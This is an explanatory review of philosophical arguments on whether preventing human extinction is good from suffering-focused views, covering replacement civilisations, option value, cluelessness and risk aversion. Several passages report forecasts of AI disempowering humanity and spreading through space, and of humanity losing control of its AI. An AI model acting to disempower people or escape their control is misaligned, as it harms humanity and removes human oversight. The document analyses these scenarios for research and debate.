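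Lexical views also have strange implications, such as that a mediocre world is better than a near-perfect one with even the slightest chance of a single unbearable experience. DiGiovanni points out that symmetrical views have a similar problem, because they imply that many lives of pure agony are better than a secure paradise if the agony comes with a tiny chance of sufficiently enormous bliss. Arrhenius has also proved that, under certain background assumptions, no ranking of populations can satisfy five principles that each look hard to deny. Given these results, it would be unwise to be certain of any exchange rate.

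### How confident can anyone be?

Anthis argues that many people who work on extinction risk have never examined their assumption that the future will be very good, and that Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider only a small part of the evidence. Among other arguments, he considers whether beings who can suffer will also have the power to leave a bad situation, and says that Americans' reported happiness has barely changed since 1972, although they have become much richer.

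Anthis gives each argument a score and combines the scores in several ways. The total comes out highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30% and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how much the total depends on the method of combining one person's judgements, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. Anthis advises treating them with great skepticism.

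Others are more optimistic. A participant in the *Discussion Thread* for Existential Choices Debate Week, an online event, thought the value of a surviving future was positive "but not robustly so". In theory, spreading happiness through space shouldn't be much harder than spreading at all, but the historical record is ambiguous. The five red-teamers mostly leaned the same way, though they had set out to argue the opposite. Three gave probabilities of 50%, 55% and 85% that reducing extinction risk is good, and a fourth gave 95% for risks from AI and 75% for other risks. The fifth gave 30% for work that only reduces extinction risk but 75% for the work people actually do, largely because work on AI alignment should also prevent suffering.

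Gloor, unusually, lists evidence that would change his mind. His guess implies that a civilisation spreading through space has roughly a 2% chance of reaching a near-best future. He might raise this to 10% if, for example, many countries banned factory farming within a couple of decades, especially for moral reasons, or if a country eliminated poverty through redistribution without serious side effects. He would also be encouraged if a major jurisdiction tightly regulated some AI algorithms for fear of creating minds that can feel.

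*Axiological Cluelessness* questions whether evidence of this kind can tell us much about the far future. Prominent estimates of the value of survival assume that people will have good lives on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years, far beyond the range of any reliable forecast. The paper also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends heavily on new knowledge, which nobody can predict. It calculates that if we know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad, reducing existential risk does less good per dollar than some global health charities.

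Popper's argument weakens projections of today's trends more than it weakens the argument from preferences. Nobody can predict what future agents will discover, but it may still be reasonable to expect more of them to want happiness than misery. The paper also considers partial ignorance, in which people know something about the far future but should give their estimates much less weight.

Even if people knew nothing about how the future would go, some would still not be indifferent to survival, because they give suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose the future is equally likely to contain either one unit of happiness or one unit of suffering. Its expected value is zero for someone who weighs the two equally, but −49.5 for someone who thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to make up for one of suffering.

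## What would happen to suffering if humanity were gone?

If humanity died out, much of the suffering on Earth would continue. Wild animals would remain, and the planet could support life for hundreds of millions more years. A later species, extraterrestrials or AI might also settle space in humanity's place. The more likely such a replacement is, and the more suffering it would cause, the weaker the suffering-based argument against human survival.

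### Wild animals left on Earth

Human extinction would end factory farming, but it would also end human pressure on wildlife. According to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying habitat. Most of these animals have short lives, so destroying a habitat prevents many more lives than it cuts short. Someone who thinks those lives contain more suffering than happiness could conclude that if humanity never left Earth, it would reduce suffering just by displacing wild animals.

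People already vaccinate some wild animals, and they might also learn to improve wild animals' lives in other ways. David Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could phase out the cruelties of nature. Matthew Rendall drew a similar conclusion in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), an essay about longtermists, who give priority to the very long-term future. If wild animals' lives are bad on balance, he wrote, the worst scenario could be one in which only humans die out.

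DiGiovanni calls wild animals one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to favour human survival, but he doubts people would do much for them. Good meat substitutes could make it easy to give up factory farming, but helping wild animals would take a large, deliberate effort. Conservationists would probably resist, and even many vegans object to intervening in nature. Governments may also expand forests to store carbon.

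DiGiovanni also argues that a remote chance of spreading wildlife into space would outweigh any improvement on Earth. He supposes a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with wild animals, which amounts to one expected Earth. Extinction would leave one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering, while survival would add one expected Earth's worth elsewhere to whatever remained here. Survival would therefore be worse unless people removed all wild-animal suffering on Earth, in which case the two outcomes would be equal.

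The result therefore depends heavily on the probability. At one in ten million, humanity's survival would be better for wild animals as long as people removed more than a tenth of the animals' suffering on Earth. DiGiovanni considers his figures conservative, since a million planets is very few compared with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Hutchinson would be surprised if humanity spread wild-animal suffering in its present form across galaxies, but a surprising outcome can still be far more likely than one in a million.

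### Who else might colonise space

Some animals would probably survive most catastrophes that killed every human, and their descendants might eventually build a civilisation. In Tremlett's 2025 debate, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubted that this would happen. Evolution has produced eyes and flight repeatedly, but Mogensen finds it plausible that it does not tend to do the same with a cumulative technological culture like that of humans, in which each generation builds on the inventions of the last. The loss of humanity might therefore end technological intelligence on Earth permanently.

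Estimates of how likely extraterrestrials are to replace us vary even more. Space may appear empty because planets like Earth are extremely rare, in which case there may be nobody to replace us. But other models, including those of the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Lukas Finnveden, imply that another civilisation probably would.

A new species on Earth would presumably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and extraterrestrials might need billions. Because the universe is expanding, a civilisation that starts colonising space later can reach less of it. AI that outlived humanity would not face this delay, since it would already have advanced technology.

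### When survival is the lesser evil

DiGiovanni gives a simple test for people who think human expansion into space would be bad. Let H be the suffering that human expansion would cause, and p the probability that other agents colonise space if humanity dies out. Let x be the number of times worse those agents would be than humans, for the same region and length of time. The expected suffering after extinction is then:

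p × x × H

Survival leads to less suffering if H is smaller than p × x × H, which means x must be greater than 1/p. If the chance of replacement is 0.2, the replacements must be more than five times as bad as humans. At 0.3, which DiGiovanni reports as Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess, they must be more than 3.3 times as bad. These thresholds are slightly too low because they leave out the replacements' late start. If the replacements could reach only half as much of the universe as humans could, the thresholds would double to 10 and about 6.7.

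If humanity went extinct, another civilization might take its place and cause suffering too. This possibility can reduce the conflict between reducing extinction risk and reducing suffering risk without removing it. The expected extra suffering caused by humanity's survival is H × (1 − p × x), where H is the suffering humanity would cause, p is the probability that another civilization would replace it, and x is the suffering that civilization would cause as a multiple of H. If p is 0.2 and x is 2, survival adds 60% as much suffering as it would if extinction left space empty.

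The possibility of replacement usually has less effect on people who expect human expansion to be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with a pessimist called Ana and an optimist called Chris. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana values human expansion at −10 and replacement at −20, while Chris values them at +10 and 0. If extinction carries a 0.3 chance of replacement, its value is −6 for Ana and still 0 for Chris. Survival is then 4 points worse than extinction for Ana, instead of 10, and still 10 points better for Chris. Someone who gave the two views equal weight would move from indifference to mildly favouring survival. If Chris thought the replacements would also do some good, survival would matter less to him than before.

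### Would the replacements be worse than humans?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humans to do better, by our standards, than any replacement. What we would value after long reflection probably depends in part on human culture and the structure of the human brain, which our descendants are more likely to share than another species is. Several readers of an early draft disagreed, saying that their considered values would not depend on being human. People who put suffering first may also share fewer values with the rest of humanity than the argument assumes.

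Over time, people have extended moral concern from their own tribe to other humans and, to some extent, to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that humans are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate. But other intelligent species may have the same trait if they evolve in similar ways.

Work by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggests that impartial concern for strangers depends heavily on particular cultures. If so, a different species might never develop it, unless economic growth tends to produce such cultures wherever it occurs.

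Agents with very strange values might create less happiness than humans, but also less suffering. In that case x could be below 1, and human survival would not mean less suffering even if humanity were otherwise certain to be replaced. Selection could raise x, because civilisations that want as much life as possible, whatever its quality, may spread further than more cautious ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves raise the possibility that humanity is worse at coordination than other species, such as a civilisation of intelligent ants, and so more likely to lose control of its AI.

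Human expansion might also affect extraterrestrials in ways other than taking up space they would have used. Michael St Jules pointed out in Tremlett's debate that our descendants could help them, harm them, or be harmed by them in a conflict.

None of these considerations is quantified, and humans are the only technological species anyone has observed. The considerations may suggest that x is somewhat above 1, but they don't support a figure as high as 5. DiGiovanni concludes that the evidence does not establish even his simplified condition, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not claim that it does.

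### Relieving suffering elsewhere

The test also leaves out suffering that already exists beyond Earth, which a surviving humanity might relieve. There may be few animals out there to rescue, as Tomasik objected, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a broader possibility in mind, which is that people may later discover that things they now ignore matter morally. They make a rough estimate in three steps, from the perspective of someone who cares only about reducing what is bad:

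1. There is a 20% chance that, with more knowledge and reflection, we would conclude that the universe already contains many beings or things we care about.
2. If so, future agents would spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving the bad states of those beings or things.
3. Altruistic spending would exceed spending on deliberate harm by 40 to 1.

Multiplying 40 by 20% and then by 25% gives 2, so agents would spend two units of resources on relief for every unit they spent on harm. If a unit spent on relief prevents as much suffering as a unit spent on harm causes, humanity would relieve twice as much suffering as it deliberately caused. DiGiovanni accepts every step except the last. Replacing the 40 with his ratio of 10 to 1, agents would spend half a unit on relief for every unit spent on harm, and humanity would deliberately cause twice as much suffering as it relieved. Relief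 and deliberate harm would be equal at a ratio of 20 to 1.

DiGiovanni thinks 40 to 1 is too optimistic partly because altruism could increase suffering. For example, agents trying to help extraterrestrials might greatly increase the extraterrestrial population, and some of the new lives would be miserable.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs wild guesses and describe the result as an upper bound, because future agents might run out of suffering to relieve. They assume that the agents' self-interested activities would do no net harm to the beings or things already out there. They also leave out the suffering of neglected digital workers. If that equalled the suffering caused by deliberate harm, it would cancel the advantage even at 40 to 1.

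### MacAskill's estimate

William MacAskill thinks human extinction would rarely leave space empty. In a comment on Hutchinson's essay on 20 May 2026, he estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He wrote that AI still spreads into space in "essentially all worlds" where it disempowers humanity. He also thought that if a biological catastrophe killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable.

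His estimate had been higher a year earlier, in Tremlett's March 2025 debate, when he tentatively gave a 1% to 5% chance that this century would bring a point of no return, after which technological intelligence would never reappear on Earth. Fin Moorhouse, another participant, thought the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth this century was much less than 1% likely, if surviving AI counts as intelligent life.

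If MacAskill is right about AI, preventing a takeover mainly changes who colonises space, not whether anyone does. The probability of replacement is then close to 1, so human survival is the lesser evil if AI would be even slightly worse than humans. DiGiovanni tentatively guesses that AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans, while Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect nearly all moral views to prefer a future guided by human values.

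The under-1% figure is less informative about other causes of extinction because it combines the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that nobody later takes humanity's place, and only the second matters for DiGiovanni's test. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something other than AI kills everyone by 2100, and a 0.5% chance that this happens and no successor ever spreads. The chance of a permanently empty future is then well below 1%, but replacement follows only half of these extinctions, so the replacements would have to be more than twice as bad as humans. If Mogensen is right that technological culture is unlikely to evolve again, replacement is rarer still. He suggested that an engineered pandemic may be the most important way for intelligent life from Earth to end.

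In the comments on Hutchinson's essay, Jari asked MacAskill whether the under-1% estimate allowed for biological dangers that might arrive before advanced AI, or for future inventions that could make it much easier to destroy the world. Tristan Katz objected to MacAskill's claim that humans would usually survive a takeover, citing arguments that extinction is the most likely result. MacAskill replied on 26 May that he saw at least an 80% chance that humanity would survive past 2100 after losing control. This disagreement hardly affects the estimate, because MacAskill expects AI to spread whether or not humans survive.

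A more damaging possibility is that the AI would feel nothing. Greg Colbourn, an advocate of a global moratorium on advanced AI, argued in Tremlett's debate that AI successors would probably not be conscious or matter morally. If he is right, and the AI creates no other minds that can suffer, it could fill the galaxy without adding any suffering, and x would be zero. Human survival could then add a great deal of suffering, just as it could if the alternative were an empty universe. MacAskill, however, thinks there is at least an 80% chance that an AI takeover would lead to many conscious AIs.

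MacAskill's view also gives optimists less reason to focus on survival. If something from Earth will almost certainly colonise space, preventing human extinction has less effect on whether there is a vast future. He thinks there is a better than even chance that some event by 2100 will meaningfully change how valuable that future is.

### A crowded universe

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a 2025 essay by Maxime Riché, introduces a series that extends the idea of replacement to the whole reachable universe. Riché hypothesises that civilisations will claim most resources in space whether or not humanity is among them, and that a human civilisation would produce about as much value as the rest.

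Riché's best guess is that other civilisations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used. The figure depends on evidential decision theory, a disputed approach that judges a choice partly by what it indicates about other agents who reason in the same way. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of us facing the same choice, and under this approach their decisions count along with ours. Universes with many civilisations contain more such copies, so they get more weight, and in those universes somebody else would use most of what we left. Riché acknowledges that the first hypothesis may be largely wrong under causal decision theory, which counts only what our own choice brings about.

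*The convergent path to the stars*, another essay in the series, argues that without information to distinguish human from alien civilisations, we should expect both to produce similar value. Nobody can predict what any civilisation will do in the far future, so only strong evidence that humanity is unusual should change that expectation much.

If "similar value" also means a similar amount of suffering, the two hypotheses can be used in DiGiovanni's test. Other civilizations would use 84% of the resources humans would have used and cause about as much suffering with them, so p × x is about 0.84. Survival would still add to total suffering, but only 16% as much as in an otherwise empty universe, and the happiness it adds would shrink by the same proportion.

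In Tremlett's debate, Tyler John found the first hypothesis plausible if there are other agents within reach, but rejected the second. He said people can steer humanity towards better futures but have no such influence over extraterrestrials. Riché replied that the hypothesis concerns how much value each civilisation should be expected to produce, not how much anyone can change it. MacAskill thought that if people's efforts could make Earth's future much better or much worse, it seemed arbitrary to pick one of those possible futures as the standard for other civilisations.

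## Can the decision be left to later generations?

People who are unsure whether humanity should spread through space could try to keep it alive and let their descendants decide. Extinction is practically irreversible, while a surviving civilisation could still choose to stay on Earth. Keeping a choice open so that better-informed people can make it later has what economists call option value. Bostrom made this argument in his 2013 paper, writing that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve and ideally improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it.

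Gloor calls one argument for leaving the decision to later generations naive. According to Gloor, some people think this option makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone who gives upside-focused views a probability of only 1% to 20%. They argue that if a downside-focused view turns out to be right, our descendants will discover this and hold back, so survival would do almost no harm.

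### Who would use the option?

An option has value only if someone is able and willing to use it. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a master's thesis in philosophy, classifies future societies by whether they could change course if the future looked bad and whether they would want to. A society with both the ability and the motivation would be wise, powerful and well coordinated, so it would probably have a good future anyway.

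Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that our descendants could reject space colonisation for moral reasons only if they had good values, an accurate idea of what expansion would bring, and the willingness to give up large economic gains. They would also have to stop every group from leaving, since a single one could start colonising by itself. If they failed to meet any one of these conditions, expansion could go ahead.

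Gloor therefore replies to the argument in the same way as Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Most of the suffering they fear would come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, or from events that pass a point of no return before anyone has reflected on them. Nobody would use the option in those futures, where it would matter most.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose our successors have a 50% chance of being good, a 40% chance of being indifferent and a 10% chance of being cruel. If good successors found that expansion would do more harm than good, they would not expand. Each figure in the last two columns is the probability of a case multiplied by its value.

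| Successors | Probability | Value of expansion | If nobody holds back | If good successors can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and expansion would go well | 25% | +60 | +15 | +15 |
| Good, but expansion would go badly | 25% | −20 | −5 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 40% | −30 | −12 | −12 |
| Cruel | 10% | −200 | −20 | −20 |
| Total | | | −22 | −17 |

The option removes only 5 of the 37 units of expected harm. Changing the successors would do more, since moving five percentage points of probability from cruel successors to indifferent ones would improve the total by 8.5 units.

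Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the option's value. They supposed that the value of the future has a 90% chance of being between −0.9 and +0.9, in arbitrary units, and found that the option adds 0.07 to the expected value. Someone who expected the future to be worth zero on average would therefore raise that estimate to 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, a perfect option that cancelled every bad future would add about 0.22. An extra 0.07 could decide the matter for someone close to indifference, but not for someone who expected an average of −0.3.

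### What remains of the argument

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this kind of option value is small but very unlikely to be negative. If future people turn down space for altruistic reasons, they will rarely do so in exactly the cases where we would have wanted them to go. Several other points also survive the reply:

- The option is worth more to someone whose doubts are mainly moral. If you trust your successors but don't know whether a downside-focused view is correct, they may be able to work it out. If you doubt that they will be altruistic at all, the option adds nothing.
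- Better knowledge can make up for somewhat different values. Even if you care about only one thing, well-informed successors who care about it and two others might still get you more of it than you could.
- Some risk of severe suffering would remain after long reflection, and careful successors could reduce it.
- Our descendants may make discoveries that change the question. Gloor mentions infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe, and anthropics, which asks what we can infer from our own existence. Either might show that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere is a bigger danger than it now seems.
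- If many people come to hold upside-focused views after long reflection, that may be a sign that the future will go well by the standards of those views.

Gloor concludes that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, but cannot make it a top priority for someone who gives upside-focused views only a small probability. Option value becomes highly relevant at higher probabilities.

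### Acting under moral uncertainty

People who can't decide between upside-focused and downside-focused views could study the arguments for longer. Gloor suggests comparing the value of what they might learn with the time it would take. If they decide to act now, they need a way to combine the two views. Combining them is a different problem from compromise between people who disagree, though some of the same methods apply.

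One method is to maximise expected value across moral theories, which means multiplying each theory's score for an action by the probability that the theory is right, then adding up the results. Brauner and Grosse-Holz apply it to an example in which someone gives equal probability to a downside-focused view and a more balanced one. If good successors colonise space, the result scores −10 on the first view and +100 on the second. If indifferent successors do, it scores −100 and −5. With both kinds of successor equally likely, the average is −3.75. If good successors can hold back from colonising when the downside-focused view is correct, the average rises to −1.25, but survival still scores below zero.

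The method works only if the theories' scores are in the same units. Suppose a donor can fund one of three projects, with these invented scores:

| Project | Upside-focused score | Downside-focused score | Average at equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves survival only | +100 | −20 | +40 |
| Prevents severe suffering only | +5 | +60 | +32.5 |
| Helps with both | +60 | +45 | +52.5 |

On these scores, the donor should choose the project that helps with both. But an upside-focused philosopher might object that a vast, happy future is worth ten times what the scores imply. Multiplying every upside-focused score by ten makes the survival project win, and it keeps winning as long as the donor gives upside-focused views a probability above about 14%. Multiplying the downside-focused scores by ten instead makes the suffering project win. Neither theory specifies how its scores compare with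 the other's, so the donor has no obvious way to choose between these scales.

Variance voting, one of the methods Gloor mentions, deals with this by rescaling the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten then doesn't affect the choice. In this example, the donor would again choose the project that helps with both.

Gloor also mentions an imagined moral parliament, in which each theory gets seats in proportion to its probability and its delegates bargain and vote. If upside-focused views have a 20% probability, they get a fifth of the seats, however high the stakes are according to those views. Their delegates could still win concessions by offering their votes on matters they care less about. In an evenly divided parliament, splitting the money between the first two projects would score +52.5 for the upside-focused delegates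 and +20 for the others. Both groups would do better with the project that helps with both extinction risk and suffering risk.

The parliament's answer is less definite when no such project exists. The outcome depends on the voting rules and on what happens if the delegates can't agree, and nobody has a uniquely correct way to set these. Under simple majority rule, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore the rest. One remedy is to give each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the seats, so that even the larger side has a reason to bargain.

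Gloor recommends that someone completely unsure whether to accept an upside-focused or a downside-focused view mostly choose projects that both views favour, and include few that harm one side unless they benefit the other much more. Someone who leans towards upside-focused views might still give high priority to preventing extinction. But on those views, improving the futures in which humanity survives is probably at least as important, and its value depends less on which view is correct.

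### Can anyone know whether preventing extinction is good?

All these methods need some estimate of what the future will be like. A more radical worry, known as cluelessness, is that nobody can justify any belief about whether preventing extinction does more good than harm.

Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, points out that two experts could know all the arguments about the long-term value of reducing existential risk and still disagree because they weigh them differently. Buhler suggests that evolution may have biased people towards optimism, since those who were hopeful about humanity's future may have had more children. A commenter called Cody replied that nobody has shown such beliefs to be heritable, and that many people feel neutral about creating happy lives, which would be surprising if evolution had favoured this kind of optimism. The evolutionary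 explanation is speculative, but experts could weigh the arguments differently even if it is wrong.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, develops a more general argument from three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect that either action would rank higher, or that they would rank equally.
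3. Our understanding of any two actions is that coarse, partly because the future contains possibilities nobody has thought of.

Impartial altruism therefore doesn't justify preferring any action over any other. People could still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion.

Suppose that reasonable ways of weighing the evidence put the value of preventing extinction anywhere from −10 to +30, compared with zero for doing nothing. DiGiovanni thinks it is arbitrary to choose any single number from such a range, including the midpoint of +10, which many people would take as a reason to go ahead. Under a strict rule called maximality, preventing extinction is better than doing nothing only if it is better on every reasonable weighing, and here it is not. He also rejects the idea that unknown effects cancel out, which would make their expected value exactly zero. Discovering one new effect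 can change what we should expect of the others, and altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

Leaving the decision to later generations would not avoid the problem. A reader of *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an online post about one of Mogensen's papers, asked in a comment why clueless people should think it good to give future decision-makers more power. Those decision-makers might choose badly, and the extra power would then make the result worse.

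#### Replies

Chappell (2026) argues in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that a person can be deeply uncertain about a question without concluding that nobody could ever form a reasonable view on it. He also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. He finds it much easier to believe that one of DiGiovanni's premises is false than that starting a nuclear war is no worse in expectation than not starting one.

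A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who knows the same facts but reaches the opposite conclusion, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell more. Chappell answered that every philosophical belief faces this challenge, including the belief that the past is a guide to the future, so people have to judge the claims on their merits. That is a fair reply to a demand for proof, but his principle is less useful for human survival than for saving one person's life, because humanity's visible effects include factory farming, and people also disagree about how to weigh those effects.

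In August 2026, an online essay competition invited people to challenge DiGiovanni's argument and drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds.

The winner, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026), argued that some preferences are justified even under DiGiovanni's assumptions. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to weigh the evidence. Action A scores +10 on the first and −10 on the second, action B scores −10 and +10, and action C scores −1 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both weighings, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B does, because its expected score is zero on each. This rules out some bad options, but it does not show whether preventing extinction is good. Clifton objected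 that an action could pass this test by being best on one weighing even if it is terrible on another.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Magnus Vinding argued that justification comes in degrees. Under maximality, a single dissenting estimate can turn a clear preference into no preference. He suggested scoring the comparison between two actions by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the range from −10 to +30, compared with zero for doing nothing, the score is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the project never did worse than doing nothing. Clifton thought the edges of such ranges were too vague for this score to be useful. If the lower edge were −30 instead of −10, the score would fall to zero.

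Another prize-winning essay defended a version of bracketing, which means basing decisions on the consequences we are not clueless about. Under this version, we consider how an action affects each individual and set aside anyone for whom we can't tell. This might justify preventing extinction for the sake of people alive today, whatever happens in the far future. DiGiovanni found the approach promising but doubted that it would settle many real choices, since even a donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

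If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, it also applies to pessimists. Someone who prioritises reducing suffering could not justify the claim that human survival will increase suffering, because that claim depends on the same uncertain estimates of space colonisation, replacement and future values.

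## Does prioritising suffering mean favouring extinction?

If people expect human survival to increase suffering, should they want humanity to die out, or even help to bring that about? Philosophers have used this question against suffering-focused ethics since the 1950s. Karl Popper had suggested replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". The strict form of this view, in which only suffering counts, is called negative utilitarianism.

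In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied with the case of a ruler who could end the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so the act would certainly reduce suffering. If only suffering counts, the ruler has a duty to do it. Smart thought we would rightly call such an act wicked.

Smart admitted that the example doesn't quite work against Popper himself, who also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. Killing everyone would presumably violate both principles. But Smart thought that anyone who took the aim of minimising suffering seriously would let it override them. Tyranny is bad largely because it leads to misery in the long run, and if everyone were killed, nobody would be left to suffer that misery.

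The objection applies most directly to the strict view, and most suffering-focused people also care about other things. Two philosophers who endorse the objection, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, even describe themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family", according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. But giving happiness some weight may not avoid the problem. In an earlier example, someone who needed 100 units of happiness to outweigh each unit of suffering valued the surviving future at −9,000. If only consequences matter, that person should also prefer painless extinction.

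A more reliable solution is to limit what people may do to each other. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism by adding a need for autonomy to the need not to suffer. If meeting some people's needs would frustrate the needs of others, Häyry calls for a fuller ethical analysis before anyone acts.

### A parallel problem for ordinary utilitarianism

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own theory. Knutsson's main reply is that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be even slightly higher. Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, but philosophers have rarely mentioned it since.

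An invented example shows how the two theories differ.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity carries on | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| Other beings replace humanity | 300 | 60 | +240 |
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A traditional utilitarian should prefer replacement, even though it increases suffering, whereas a negative utilitarian should prefer the empty world and rank replacement last. Each theory therefore favours killing everyone in a case where the other forbids it.

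Defenders of traditional utilitarianism might say that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson answers that this means little unless they explain how to count situations. He also thinks that killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is easier to justify than killing to create extra happiness.

The parallel is close but not exact. A traditional utilitarian counts a happy person's death as a loss that something else has to make up for, whereas a strict negative utilitarian sees no loss to the victim in a painless death. Smart pointed out that, on the negative view, such a death would even benefit the victim by sparing them later suffering. Knutsson would deny that the victim loses any happiness, because he doubts that any experience is better than neutral. He writes that his own major accomplishments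 have mainly brought relief. Many people would describe their best experiences differently, which gives them a reason to find the negative theory's implication worse than the traditional theory's.

Even so, some critics of negative utilitarianism accept much of the parallel. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and so do little to help anyone choose between the two. He looked for new objections without such counterparts.

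However, Knutsson only compares the two theories, so someone who is sure that killing everyone would be wrong could conclude that both are false. Many other theories may have the same problem. Michael Da Silva argues that on most plausible consequentialist theories, human extinction is not necessarily bad, because large enough gains for the present generation could offset the loss of future lives.

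### How aversion to risk can count against survival

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raises a similar problem in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). Happiness and suffering count equally in the paper, but people may be cautious about gambling with them.

Suppose a birdwatcher called Sheila can visit either a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, but it seems reasonable to choose the first.

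The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this choice. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected value multiplies each improvement by p itself, but for a cautious person R(p) is smaller than p. If R(p) is p^1.5, a 50% chance counts as about 35%, so the gamble is worth about 35 species to Sheila.

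Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, and the last column shows the weight that someone as cautious as Sheila gives each future.

| Future | Value | Probability | Cautious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | +10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
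| Extinction within a century | +10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

Under ordinary expected value, the long happy future counts 100 times as much as the long miserable one because it is 100 times as likely. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is then worth about a billion years of very happy life. Under the cautious weights, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely in the same proportion, so a cautious person should judge that it does more harm than good. In Pettigrew's model, such a person should prefer an imaginary charity that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity over one that works for its survival.

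Pettigrew also gives a stronger argument, meant to apply even to people who don't mind risk. He imagines a climber leading a group roped together, so if she falls, everyone will be badly hurt. Three of the group's eight members would rather turn back, but she can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since many people are cautious, and future people probably will be too, everyone might have to weigh risks cautiously when choosing for future generations.

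He doesn't endorse the result and says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw. He hopes the paper will make people think harder about risk without changing where they donate. In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), he hoped the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. He also mentions there that Buchak had used her theory to argue that preventing extinction should take priority over improving the health of people alive now.

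The result holds for any starting probability of extinction, but it depends on other assumptions. If the long miserable future had a probability of one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, someone as cautious as Sheila would favour survival. Pettigrew finds that the same person would also favour survival if art, knowledge and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable.

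Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that extinction may be a poor way to avoid a miserable future. Suppose two projects cut the chance of that future equally, but one makes extinction more likely and the other makes a good or mediocre future more likely. The second is better whatever your attitude to risk. Work against permanent totalitarianism might make a good or mediocre future more likely in this way, and it could also help people alive today. This is a strong reply to both of Pettigrew's arguments, though it assumes that such work is effective enough to compete with making extinction more likely.

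They also doubt that anyone can take future people's attitudes to risk into account. Suppose a parent can have a child now, who will be cautious and is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. Or the parent can wait and have a different child, who will enjoy risk but is certain to have a merely satisfactory life. The first child's caution favours waiting, and the second child's taste for risk favours having a child now, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude favours the other choice. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues more generally that no known method of combining people's attitudes both respects them properly and gives acceptable results when a choice affects who will exist. These objections weaken Pettigrew's stronger argument, but not the argument that starts from a person's own caution.

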